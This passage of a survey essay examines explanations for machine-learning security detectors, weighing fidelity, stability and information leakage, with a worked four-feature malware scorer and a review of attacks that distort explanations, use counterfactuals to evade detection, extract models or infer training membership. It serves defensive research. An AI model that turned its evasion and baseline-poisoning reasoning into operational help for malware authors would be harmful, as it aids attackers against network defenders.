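# Trade-offs between fidelity, stability and leakage in explanations under adaptive attack

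## Explanations in security products and the people who attack them

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular answer. Security products use machine learning to judge whether a file is malicious, whether network traffic belongs to an attack and whether a login comes from the account's real owner, and some show analysts reasons along with the verdict. These reasons help the people who defend a network, but they can also help those who attack it. Researchers therefore study three properties of explanations together: fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the model computes; stability, or how little it changes when the input changes slightly; and leakage, or what an attacker can learn from it about the model, its training data or the input being explained.

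### From a score to an alert

Most of these models are classifiers, which compute a score from measurements called features. The product raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors of this kind. The features for an Android app included the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code, and those for a PDF file included the number of sections and fonts. Traffic classifiers may use the length of a connection and its port numbers, and a login monitor may count recent failed attempts.

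Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) describe how sensors on computers and the network produce low-level alerts, which a central system correlates and ranks. Analysts then sort through the remaining alerts, confirm the real attacks and repair the damage. An analyst may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026), and an explanation cuts the time it takes to confirm one.

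*PROVEX* (2025), a research prototype for intrusion alerts, describes a possible display that breaks an attack on a web server into three events: the server program started a command shell, the shell read the system's file of user accounts, and the shell then sent data to an outside address. These events show an analyst where to look next, which a score of 0.97 alone would not.

Security products have reasons besides speed to explain their decisions. When a product blocks traffic automatically, knowing why a device lost its connection lets an administrator decide whether to restore it, as *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) points out. Analysts also tend to trust opaque verdicts too much or too little, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes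 as a persistent barrier to adoption. Some contracts also require analysts to give clients a justification, according to *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022).

The people who build the models also need explanations. Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector of botnet traffic on a public dataset, and the explanations showed that it relied heavily on the time at which a connection began. They took one harmless connection that the detector had rated 65% likely to be malicious and moved its start time back four weeks, and the detector then rated it 94% likely to be harmless. Accuracy on test data from the same source would not have exposed the fault.

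It is less certain how much explanations help analysts in their daily work. Only 14% of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed tested their explanations on users. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a later controlled study with security practitioners, found that the style of explanation significantly affects how well users calibrate their trust, how accurately they decide and how much mental effort they use, so a badly chosen style can presumably do harm.

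### Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

People can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom, but they can't do this with a large neural network, so its users depend on post-hoc explanations. These are computed after the model makes a decision, and each accounts for that one decision. Many are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the decision.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers with a single backward pass through the network and took the size of each pixel's entry as that pixel's importance. The method needs access to the model's internals.

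*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. The 2016 version makes many variations of the input by randomly removing parts of it, collects the model's score for each, and fits a linear model to those scores, with the variations nearest the input counting most. This linear model is called a surrogate because it imitates the model being explained, and its weights serve as the explanation.

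*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average score, reveals the input's features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected score, averaged over every possible order of revealing them. The credits always add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score.

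A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the model would have judged differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Ideally, the counterfactual differs as little as possible from the original input.

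### A malware scorer with four features

Consider a scorer for Windows programs that checks four yes/no features. Is the program packed, meaning compressed or scrambled so that its code is hard to read? Does it lack a digital signature? Does it write an autorun key, a system setting that makes it start by itself? Does it carry valid version information, as most commercial software does? Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and

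score = 2.0 × packed + 1.5 × unsigned + 1.0 × autorun key − 1.8 × valid version information − 2.0.

The scorer flags every file with a score above zero. One file is packed and unsigned, writes an autorun key and has no valid version information, which is written as (1, 1, 1, 0). It scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 2.5, so the scorer flags it.

For a linear model like this one, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its weight times (its value minus its average). The calculation starts with every feature at its average and replaces the averages with the true values one at a time. Each replacement changes the score by the feature's weight times the difference, regardless of which features have already been replaced. Each feature therefore gets the same credit in all 24 possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives that same credit.

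| Feature | Weight | Average over all files | This file | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Unsigned | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 |
| Autorun key | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Valid version information | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.8 × −0.6 = 1.08 |
| Sum | | | | 4.18 |

The average score of a linear model equals the score of the average input, so one can compute it from the averages alone: 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.08 − 2.0 = −1.68. The flagged file lies 2.5 − (−1.68) = 4.18 above that, which is the sum of the four SHAP values. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models prints the intercept, here −2.0, as the starting point. Their general definition uses the average score, and only the average makes the sum come out right.)

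The version information has a positive SHAP value despite its negative weight, because 60% of files have it and its absence counts against this file. The gradient gives this feature −1.8, since the gradient of a linear score is its weights, which are the same for every file. LIME would leave the feature out. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe the sampling, the variations only remove what is present, so none would contain version information, and the surrogate would report 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for the other three features. An analyst could get any of these three explanations for the same verdict. All are computed correctly, but they measure different things, which is part of why it is hard to say whether an explanation matches its model.

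The counterfactual explanation instead gives changes that would have cleared the file. No single change is enough, since even unpacking the file, the most effective one, leaves a score of 0.5. With two changes, adding valid version information and removing the autorun key, the file would have scored −0.3 and passed.

The SHAP figures depend on how the features that have not yet been revealed are filled in. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. The formula above treats the features as if they varied independently, while the alternative infers the hidden features from the known ones. For example, if packed files are usually unsigned, learning that a file is packed also raises the expected value of "unsigned", and the two features share the credit. Under this alternative, even a feature that the model never uses can receive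 credit. In a model that predicted deaths from health-survey data, body mass index received credit although the model did not use it, because it correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues recommend the independent version when the aim is to explain the model itself, and they tested it on loan decisions. They set each applicant's features to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the independent version.

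That result has a drawback in security, because attributions that show loan applicants what to change do the same for malware authors.

### What the attacker wants

Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries among the users of explanations, along with model designers and model users. These adversaries have three aims: to distort the explanation an analyst sees, to learn the model so they can evade or copy it, and to learn about training records or other users' inputs. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, surveys more than 70 publications on such attacks.

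Distortion changes the reasons given for a verdict while leaving the verdict roughly the same. The attacker can alter the input slightly, or tamper with the model or the explainer. In the four-feature scorer, tampering with the reference collection of files may be enough, because the SHAP values depend on that collection's averages. Suppose an attacker slips in enough packed files to raise the average for "packed" from 0.3 to 0.9. The flagged file still scores 2.5, but the credit for packing falls from 1.4 to 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the strongest reason for suspicion becomes the weakest. The values still add up correctly because the average score has also risen, to −0.48, so an analyst who checked the sum would notice nothing.

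Faithful explanations can help an attacker evade the classifier. Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes a classifier misjudge it, as "a counterfactual by a different name". They note that the usual attack methods spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas a helpful counterfactual changes only a few. A counterfactual such as "add version information and drop the autorun key" therefore gives a malware author a short list of changes to make. Attributions can also help attackers. In one case that Nadeem and colleagues review, researchers used an attribution method to find a few bytes in a malware file's header, and altering them was enough to evade a detector.

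Evasion is even easier when the attacker has a copy of the model. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the replies, and trains a working copy, or surrogate, on them. The attacker can then test new malware on the surrogate without alerting the vendor. Extraction also gives away the work the vendor put into the product. Explanations add information to every reply, and for the four-feature scorer one gradient explanation would reveal all four weights.

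The third aim concerns people and organisations whose data passed through the system. Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the model's training data. Pachl and colleagues give the example of a hospital's model for a rare disease, where a positive answer would disclose that a named person's medical records helped to train it. In security, the record might be a confidential document that a customer once uploaded for scanning. Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the data itself, such as a face from the output of a face classifier. The usual formal protection against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation releases. If the computation were run once with the record and once without it, no result could be much more likely in one run than in the other. The designer decides in advance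 how large a difference to allow.

In practice, designers meet this requirement by adding random noise. If the averages in the scorer came from 1,000 files, swapping one file for another could move the average for "packed" by at most 0.001, and the SHAP value for packing by at most 0.002. Noise that hides a shift of that size protects the file but makes the SHAP value slightly inaccurate.

The knowledge and access an attacker needs depend on the aim. According to Pachl and colleagues, most published distortion attacks assume the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and the explanation method, which suits a malicious insider better than a stranger. Privacy and model extraction attacks often need only the ability to send inputs and read the replies, which any customer has.

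An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Designers of security products should expect such attackers, and a defense evaluated only against attackers who don't know how it works remains largely untested.

An analyst reviewing a flagged file wants an explanation that is correct, safe from manipulation, and of no use to the file's author. In the four-feature scorer, the SHAP values are exactly correct, but an attacker with access to the reference files can shift them, and anyone who reads them learns which features to change. Can one explanation be faithful, stable and non-revealing at once?

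## Fidelity: whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers commonly measure fidelity in four ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the formulas below, f is the model's score, x is the input whose verdict is being explained, and φ_j is the attribution of feature j.

### Four ways to test an explanation

Completeness is the sum rule that SHAP obeys, with the average score taken over a set of reference inputs called the baseline:

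φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

The baseline may be the training data or a single input, such as one with every feature at zero.

For LIME and other methods that explain through a surrogate g, the natural test is how closely g imitates f around x. LIME picks the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over variations z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

Here π(z) gives more weight to variations near x. According to *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023), researchers mainly use "fidelity" to mean this agreement between a model and its surrogate.

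A deletion test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records what happens to the score. Warnecke and colleagues call their version descriptive accuracy:

DA_k = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to 0).

If the explanation has picked out the features that matter, the score falls quickly as k grows.

Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity, which treats the attributions as a prediction. The tester makes a random change to the input, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and compares the prediction with the real fall. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a paper about conflicting tests of this kind, writes the measure as

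infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Here I is the change, which the tester subtracts from the input, and φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero. The tester chooses which changes to draw. If subtracting I always gives the same baseline input, zero infidelity is equivalent to the sum rule, except that each attribution is treated as a slope.

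The four-feature malware scorer shows how these tests can disagree. The table lists the attributions for its flagged file in the order packing, missing signature, autorun key and version information. The sum rule requires them to add up to 4.18. Infidelity is measured by removing one of the three features present in the file, chosen at random with equal probability.

| Explanation | Attributions | Sum | Score after deleting the top two | Infidelity |
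|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.4, 0.9, 0.8, 1.08 | 4.18 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, none | 4.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, −1.8 | 2.7 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Autorun key only | 0, 0, 4.18, 0 | 4.18 | 1.5 | 5.45 |

SHAP passes the sum rule but does poorly on deletion. It ranks version information second, but the file has none, so deleting it changes nothing and the file stays flagged. LIME and the gradient clear the file with two deletions, but they break the sum rule. The made-up explanation in the last row wrongly credits the autorun key with everything, yet it satisfies the sum rule as exactly as SHAP does.

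Small changes to the tests reverse some of these results. If the deletion test sets features to their averages instead of zero, replacing SHAP's top two features lowers the score to 0.02, while replacing LIME's top two lowers it only to 0.20. LIME would also satisfy the sum rule if the baseline were a file with all four features at zero, since that file scores −2.0, making the gap 4.5. LIME does worse if the infidelity test may add version information, which lowers the score by 1.8. The gradient predicts this drop exactly, LIME predicts no change, and SHAP's value of +1.08, read as a slope, predicts a rise. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the baseline and the feature changes used to compute it.

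### Six methods on four security models

The most direct evidence from security dates from 2019, when Warnecke and colleagues ran their comparison on detectors with four to six network layers. Drebin+ classifies Android apps and has a dataset of 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ classifies PDF files using 135 features, and DAMD uses the raw bytecode of Android apps. VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code.

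Three of the six explanation methods need only the model's outputs: LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear models and was designed for security. The other three use the network's internals. One of these is the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input and adds up the gradient along the way:

φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

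Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score backwards through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where a lower figure means that the score collapsed sooner and the explanation was better.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
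| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP performed best on average, and on DAMD they were the only methods whose top features substantially affected the model's prediction. Part of that lead may come from the test, which sets deleted features to zero, because an all-zero input is also the usual starting point for Integrated Gradients. LIME and LEMNA learned from only 500 variations of each input, which is very few for DAMD, where one app can have more than 500,000 features.

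Deletion was one of six criteria that Warnecke and colleagues used. They also wanted explanations to be sparse, because an analyst can't review thousands of features. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions as relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048. Their third criterion, which they call completeness, requires a method to produce a usable explanation for every input, and is unrelated to the sum rule. Methods that see only the model's outputs often failed this criterion, since randomly deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, which leaves the surrogate nothing to learn from. Only 31% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ had at least 5% of their variations classified as malicious, and for one of these apps SHAP returned only zeros.

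The remaining criteria were agreement between repeated runs, speed and resistance to attack. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app. Warnecke and colleagues gave all six methods the lowest rating for resistance, based on published attacks and without running any themselves. They recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP overall, and LIME for people without access to the model.

### Plausible, similar and stable explanations

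The same study shows how fidelity differs from plausibility, which is whether an explanation makes sense to an analyst. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones contained, and an analyst would accept this as a reason. It also relied on the number of trailer sections and of boxes in US letter size, which have hardly anything to do with security. A faithful explanation has to list those features too, even though leaving them out would make it more plausible.

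An analyst can also mistakenly attribute information to the model that it never received. VulDeePecker replaces the numbers in a program with placeholders before passing the code to the network. When an explanation highlights two placeholders, an analyst with the source code open will naturally read them as buffer sizes of 50 and 100 characters, although the network had no access to those values.

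Similarity to another explanation is also a weak substitute for fidelity, because it is evidence of fidelity only if the other explanation is faithful. Researchers often measure similarity as the share of top ten features that two explanations have in common. Warnecke and colleagues trained three copies of each of two detectors on the original's answers and explained the copies with LRP. For Drebin+, the copies' explanations shared about 85% of their top features with one another but only about 70% with the original's. For the PDF detector, the overlap with the original's explanations was about 55%.

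A stable explanation can be wrong every time. If a tool gave "the file is packed" as the reason for every verdict, its explanations would never change, and they would be false for every file that isn't packed. In the 2019 experiment, the gradient returned the same top features on every run but did poorly on DAMD's deletion test. Stability and fidelity can conflict, but they don't always. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* reports that Yeh and colleagues found smoothing can make an explanation slightly less sensitive to small input changes without raising its infidelity.

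### Why SHAP can miss what the model does nearby

Integrated Gradients scored best on the deletion test and SHAP satisfies the sum rule, but both have a weakness that neither test detects. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, users cannot reliably infer from either method how the model behaves near the input.

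The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method obeys the sum rule for every model, input and baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose a traffic detector uses the length of a connection, and the baseline is a single connection of 10 seconds. A connection of 60 seconds scores 3. Three detectors could all give that score:

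- Detector A scores 1 at 10 seconds and rises steadily, so longer connections look worse.
- Detector B also scores 1 at 10 seconds, but it climbs to 4 at 50 seconds and then falls, so that near 60 seconds longer connections look better.
- Detector C behaves exactly like A between 50 and 70 seconds but scores 5 at 10 seconds.

With one feature, the sum rule fixes the attribution as the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Models A and B both get 3 − 1 = 2, although they respond in opposite ways to a slightly longer connection. Model C gets 3 − 5 = −2, even though an analyst who tried only connections of around 60 seconds could not tell it from A. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, but the question was about behavior near 60 seconds. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since one can always pick a model in which only the connection length matters.

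Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general: for any local behavior and any attribution value, some model has both. They then treat the user as someone running a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls". Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the least favorable model. A user who sees only the attribution faces the limit

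specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, which is already the limit.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside that neighborhood. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to combine any local behavior with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, such as connection lengths and file sizes. It does not cover yes/no features, such as the permissions in Drebin+.

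The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained detectors may be better behaved than B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of any complete and linear attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could reveal if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of the gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of the datasets came from security, so the size of the effect on a malware detector is still unknown.

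The theorem does not rule out every way of learning what a model does. A SHAP value still correctly accounts for the gap between the input and the baseline, which is why it can do well when a test moves features to their averages, as in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues. SHAP values can also reveal the weights of a linear model. In the malware scorer, anyone who knows that 60% of files have version information can divide its SHAP value of 1.08 by 0 − 0.6 and recover the true weight, −1.8. For small enough changes, the gradient identifies exactly which features the model responds to. Anyone who can run the detector can also change the feature and see how the score changes, without using attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying when no reliable method exists for the task.

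### When a faithful explanation tells the reader nothing

Suppose a product explained every alert with "the model computed this score from the file's features". The sentence would be true and would never change, but no analyst could use it. In the preprint *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue that such explanations meet the usual criteria, and they define an additional criterion.

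Their definition starts from everything the model could be, given what the reader already knows. Seeing the prediction for x rules out every candidate that would have given a different one. Seeing the explanation rules out every candidate that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the candidates that survive form a less complex set than before:

Rad(candidates after the explanation) < Rad(candidates after the prediction alone).

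Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation that rules out a few candidate functions is not enough if the remaining ones can still fit almost any labels.

How much an explanation reveals depends on what the reader already knows. One gradient reveals the malware scorer's weights only to a reader who knows that the scorer is linear. A reader who knows only that the scorer is smooth learns its slope at one point, which doesn't determine how it behaves even a short distance away.

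Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable. SHAP values and anchors (simple rules meant to guarantee the verdict) are uninformative for decision trees in general. All of these become informative under stronger assumptions, such as shallow trees or a limit on how quickly the score can change. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. Vendors could publish such limits and guarantees, but attackers would see them too.

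These results concern tabular data, and they depend on Rademacher complexity being the right measure. An explanation that barely narrows the set of possible models might still help an analyst choose between two likely causes of an alert. The results are much more damaging for an auditor who has to rule out hidden behavior.

### Simple explanations of complex models

Two recent preprints ask whether any explanation, by any method, can be both simple and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. They measure simplicity by length, since people can't absorb very long explanations, and prove that, apart from small terms,

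average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y|x).

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for input x, so the first term is small for a good model. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and it is large when the task is complex. If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation must be long.

The inequality constrains explanations of models that generate text or images, but hardly constrains those of a malware detector with two possible verdicts. The verdict fits in one bit, so C(y|x) never exceeds a small constant and a short explanation easily satisfies the inequality. Suzuki and Wang also leave partly faithful explanations to future work, and nearly all explanations in use are of this kind.

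Rao's argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies to detectors. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model, and measures the complexity of each by its shortest program. If the explanation's program is clearly shorter than the model's, the two must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise the shorter program would also compute the model, which would then be no more complex than the explanation. Rao also describes a trilemma in which regulators can't have unrestricted capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

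The proof guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that never occurs. Explanations of one decision also have less to cover, and Rao argues that they can be far simpler than explanations of a whole model. That is clearly right for very small neighborhoods, where the score barely changes. For larger ones, his proof uses a short program that returns the right value for each part of the neighborhood, but the proof omits the space needed to store those values.

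*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter essay on Rao's paper, points out that an explanation may match the model on every input the system normally receives, but that this is no longer reassuring when an adversary deliberately creates inputs on which the two disagree. Malware authors routinely do this by producing files that no one has seen before.

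## Stability: why it conflicts with fidelity and with itself

An explanation is called stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. This definition doesn't specify which input changes count as slight, how much the explanation may change, or whether it must still stay similar when the model's prediction changes too. Researchers have answered these questions differently, and protecting explanations against one kind of attacker can help another. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) surveys attacks on explanations and puts the competing definitions into one scheme.

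### What a promise of stability covers

Each definition in the scheme has two parts. A restriction selects the pairs of inputs that the promise covers, and a constraint limits how much the explanations of such a pair may differ. Let x be the original input, x̃ the changed one and h(x) the explanation of x. An explanation method is stable around x if

for every x̃: restriction(x, x̃) ⇒ constraint(x, x̃),

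and it is stable in general if this holds for every x as well.

The restriction may require that the two inputs lie within a distance δ of each other, that the model puts them in the same class, or both, or there may be no restriction. Noppel and Wressnegger justify the same-class condition by pointing out that a change of class changes the question. "Why is this file malicious?" and "Why is this file harmless?" can have very different answers, even for two nearly identical files.

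The constraint takes one of three forms:

- Equal: h(x) and h(x̃) are the same.
- Similar: the distance between h(x) and h(x̃) is at most ε.
- Lipschitz-bounded: the distance between h(x) and h(x̃) is at most K × the distance between x and x̃.

All three ignore overall scale, so one may multiply an explanation by any positive number before comparing it with another. If two inputs are within 0.1 of each other, a Lipschitz bound with K = 2 keeps their explanations within 0.2, so it implies similarity. The converse is false, because two "similar" explanations may differ by the full ε however close their inputs are.

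Four restrictions and three constraints give twelve definitions, and papers often use one name for several of them. Noppel and Wressnegger found that "attributional robustness" means a Lipschitz bound in one paper and similarity among nearby inputs of the same class in others. Definitions also differ in how they measure distance. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that the usual numerical distance between explanations diverges from human perception, and they instead measure the stability of the top-ranked features, which suits an analyst who reads only the top ten.

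The strictest definitions of stability are useless because they allow only one explanation for all inputs. Some require this directly. Others require equal explanations only for nearby inputs, which has the same effect when features vary continuously, because a chain of nearby inputs connects any two inputs and the explanation can't change at any link. A faithful explanation can therefore meet these definitions only if the model responds the same way everywhere, as the four-feature malware scorer does.

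Yes/no features need separate treatment because they have no values between 0 and 1, so changing one moves a file by a distance of 1. If δ is smaller than 1, no file has any neighbors and every explanation method passes. If δ is 1, a chain of single changes connects any two files, so only a method that gives every file the same explanation passes the equality test. Distance is also a poor measure of what an attacker can do. A malware author can add thousands of unused strings to a program without changing its behavior, so two versions of the same attack may lie far apart. Noppel and Wressnegger list a limit that fits this case better, which lets the attacker change only certain features.

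### Three kinds of attack and the defender's dilemma

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker wants to change.

- An explanation-preserving attack changes the verdict and keeps the explanation. Some defenses look for manipulated inputs by inspecting explanations, and this attack aims to get past them.
- A prediction-preserving attack keeps the verdict and changes the explanation. The alert still appears, but its reasons might look like those of a false alarm.
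- A dual attack changes both. A malicious file passes as harmless, with an explanation to match.

A vendor that expects prediction-preserving attacks needs explanations to be stable only among nearby inputs with the same prediction. This requirement does not cover a dual attacker, who changes the prediction. To cover this attack, the vendor can require stable explanations across all nearby inputs, whatever their predictions. But an explanation-preserving attacker can then change the prediction while the vendor's own defense keeps the explanation stable.

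The vendor could add a rule that the explanation must change by more than some threshold whenever the verdict flips. This exposes the explanation-preserving attack. But some dual attackers want only a flipped verdict and an explanation that differs greatly from the old one, and the rule helps them with the second goal by requiring the explanation to change.

| What the vendor promises for nearby inputs | Prediction-preserving attack | Dual attack | Explanation-preserving attack |
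|---|---|---|---|
| Similar explanations if the verdict is the same | Limited | Not covered | Not covered |
| Similar explanations in every case | Limited | Limited | Helped |
| Similar if the verdict is the same, clearly different if it flips | Limited | Helped if any different explanation will do | Exposed |

The four-feature scorer shows the problem in its simplest form. Its gradient never changes, so it meets all twelve definitions of stability. Adding version information and removing the autorun key clears the flagged file, but the gradient stays at 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −1.8, so it doesn't show that the verdict changed. The SHAP values change from 1.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.08 to 1.4, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.72, and they satisfy a Lipschitz bound with K equal to the largest weight, 2.0. They are less stable than the gradient but more useful to someone who wants to know whether the verdict has changed.

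The dilemma's severity depends on how the product uses explanations. If it explains only its alerts, a file that evades detection has no explanation for the attacker to preserve. The dilemma is serious for products that explain every verdict or use explanations to check verdicts automatically. It also matters when an attacker makes harmless files trigger alerts to waste analysts' time, because convincing explanations make the false alarms slower to dismiss.

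### Why curvature makes gradients easy to distort

Unlike the gradient of a linear model, that of a neural network can change sharply over a short distance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this to mount prediction-preserving attacks on an image classifier. For each of six explanation methods they took 100 photographs and gave each one a target, namely the explanation of another randomly chosen photograph. They then searched for a slightly altered photograph x̃ that made this sum as small as possible:

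‖h(x̃) − target‖² + γ × ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖².

The left-hand term shrinks as the explanation approaches the target. The right-hand term keeps the network's outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between them.

The search uses second derivatives, but these were zero almost everywhere in the network because it consisted of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy with smoothed units, then tested the altered photographs on the original network. The explanations closely matched their targets, no photograph changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the explanation of a photograph of a cat. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

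Geometry explains why so little movement was enough. All inputs with the same score as x form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along this surface, and the gradient changes direction quickly where the surface bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance traveled along it. On a heavily folded surface, this distance can be long even when the original and altered inputs are close together.

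A follow-up by Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a simpler bound, which does not require a constant score. It uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each feature changes. Adding up the Hessian along any path from x to x̃ gives the total change in the gradient. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then

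‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x̃)‖ ≤ H* × length of the path.

The shortest path is a straight line, so this is a Lipschitz bound with K = H*.

A single unit illustrates the bound. The softplus function, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), is a smooth version of ReLU that bends more sharply as β increases. Its second derivative never exceeds β/4. When the input moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the output rises by 0.05 for every β, but the slope changes more when β is larger.

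| | β = 100 (sharp bend) | β = 1 (gentle bend) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at −0.05 | 0.007 | 0.488 |
| Slope at 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.512 |
| Actual change in slope | 0.987 | 0.025 |
| Largest change the bound allows, β/4 × 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.025 |

With the sharp bend, a tiny change to the input turns an unimportant feature into a very important one. The bound is loose for the sharp bend and almost exact for the gentle one. Greater curvature and larger network weights both raise H*, so training can reduce it. The 2020 experiments on this idea perturbed images with random noise, an easier test than a deliberate search by an attacker.

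The bound applies only partly to security. It covers the plain gradient, and Noppel and Wressnegger caution that results of this kind don't directly apply to the methods people use, which often take absolute values or combine several gradients. Ensembles of decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores are flat between sudden jumps. The bound holds for a neural network with yes/no features if the Hessian stays small at the in-between values that no real file has. It weakens as the attacker changes more features. Switching 400 of them moves the input a distance of √400 = 20, so the bound allows the gradient to change twenty times as much as it does for one switch.

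### Why helpful advice has to jump

Gentle curvature does not remove every conflict. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, start from what an explanation is for. People affected by a decision may want recourse, meaning a change they can actually make that would give them a better outcome. An attribution method is recourse-sensitive if its output φ(x), read as a direction, always points toward such a change:

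φ(x) = α × (y − x) for some α > 0,

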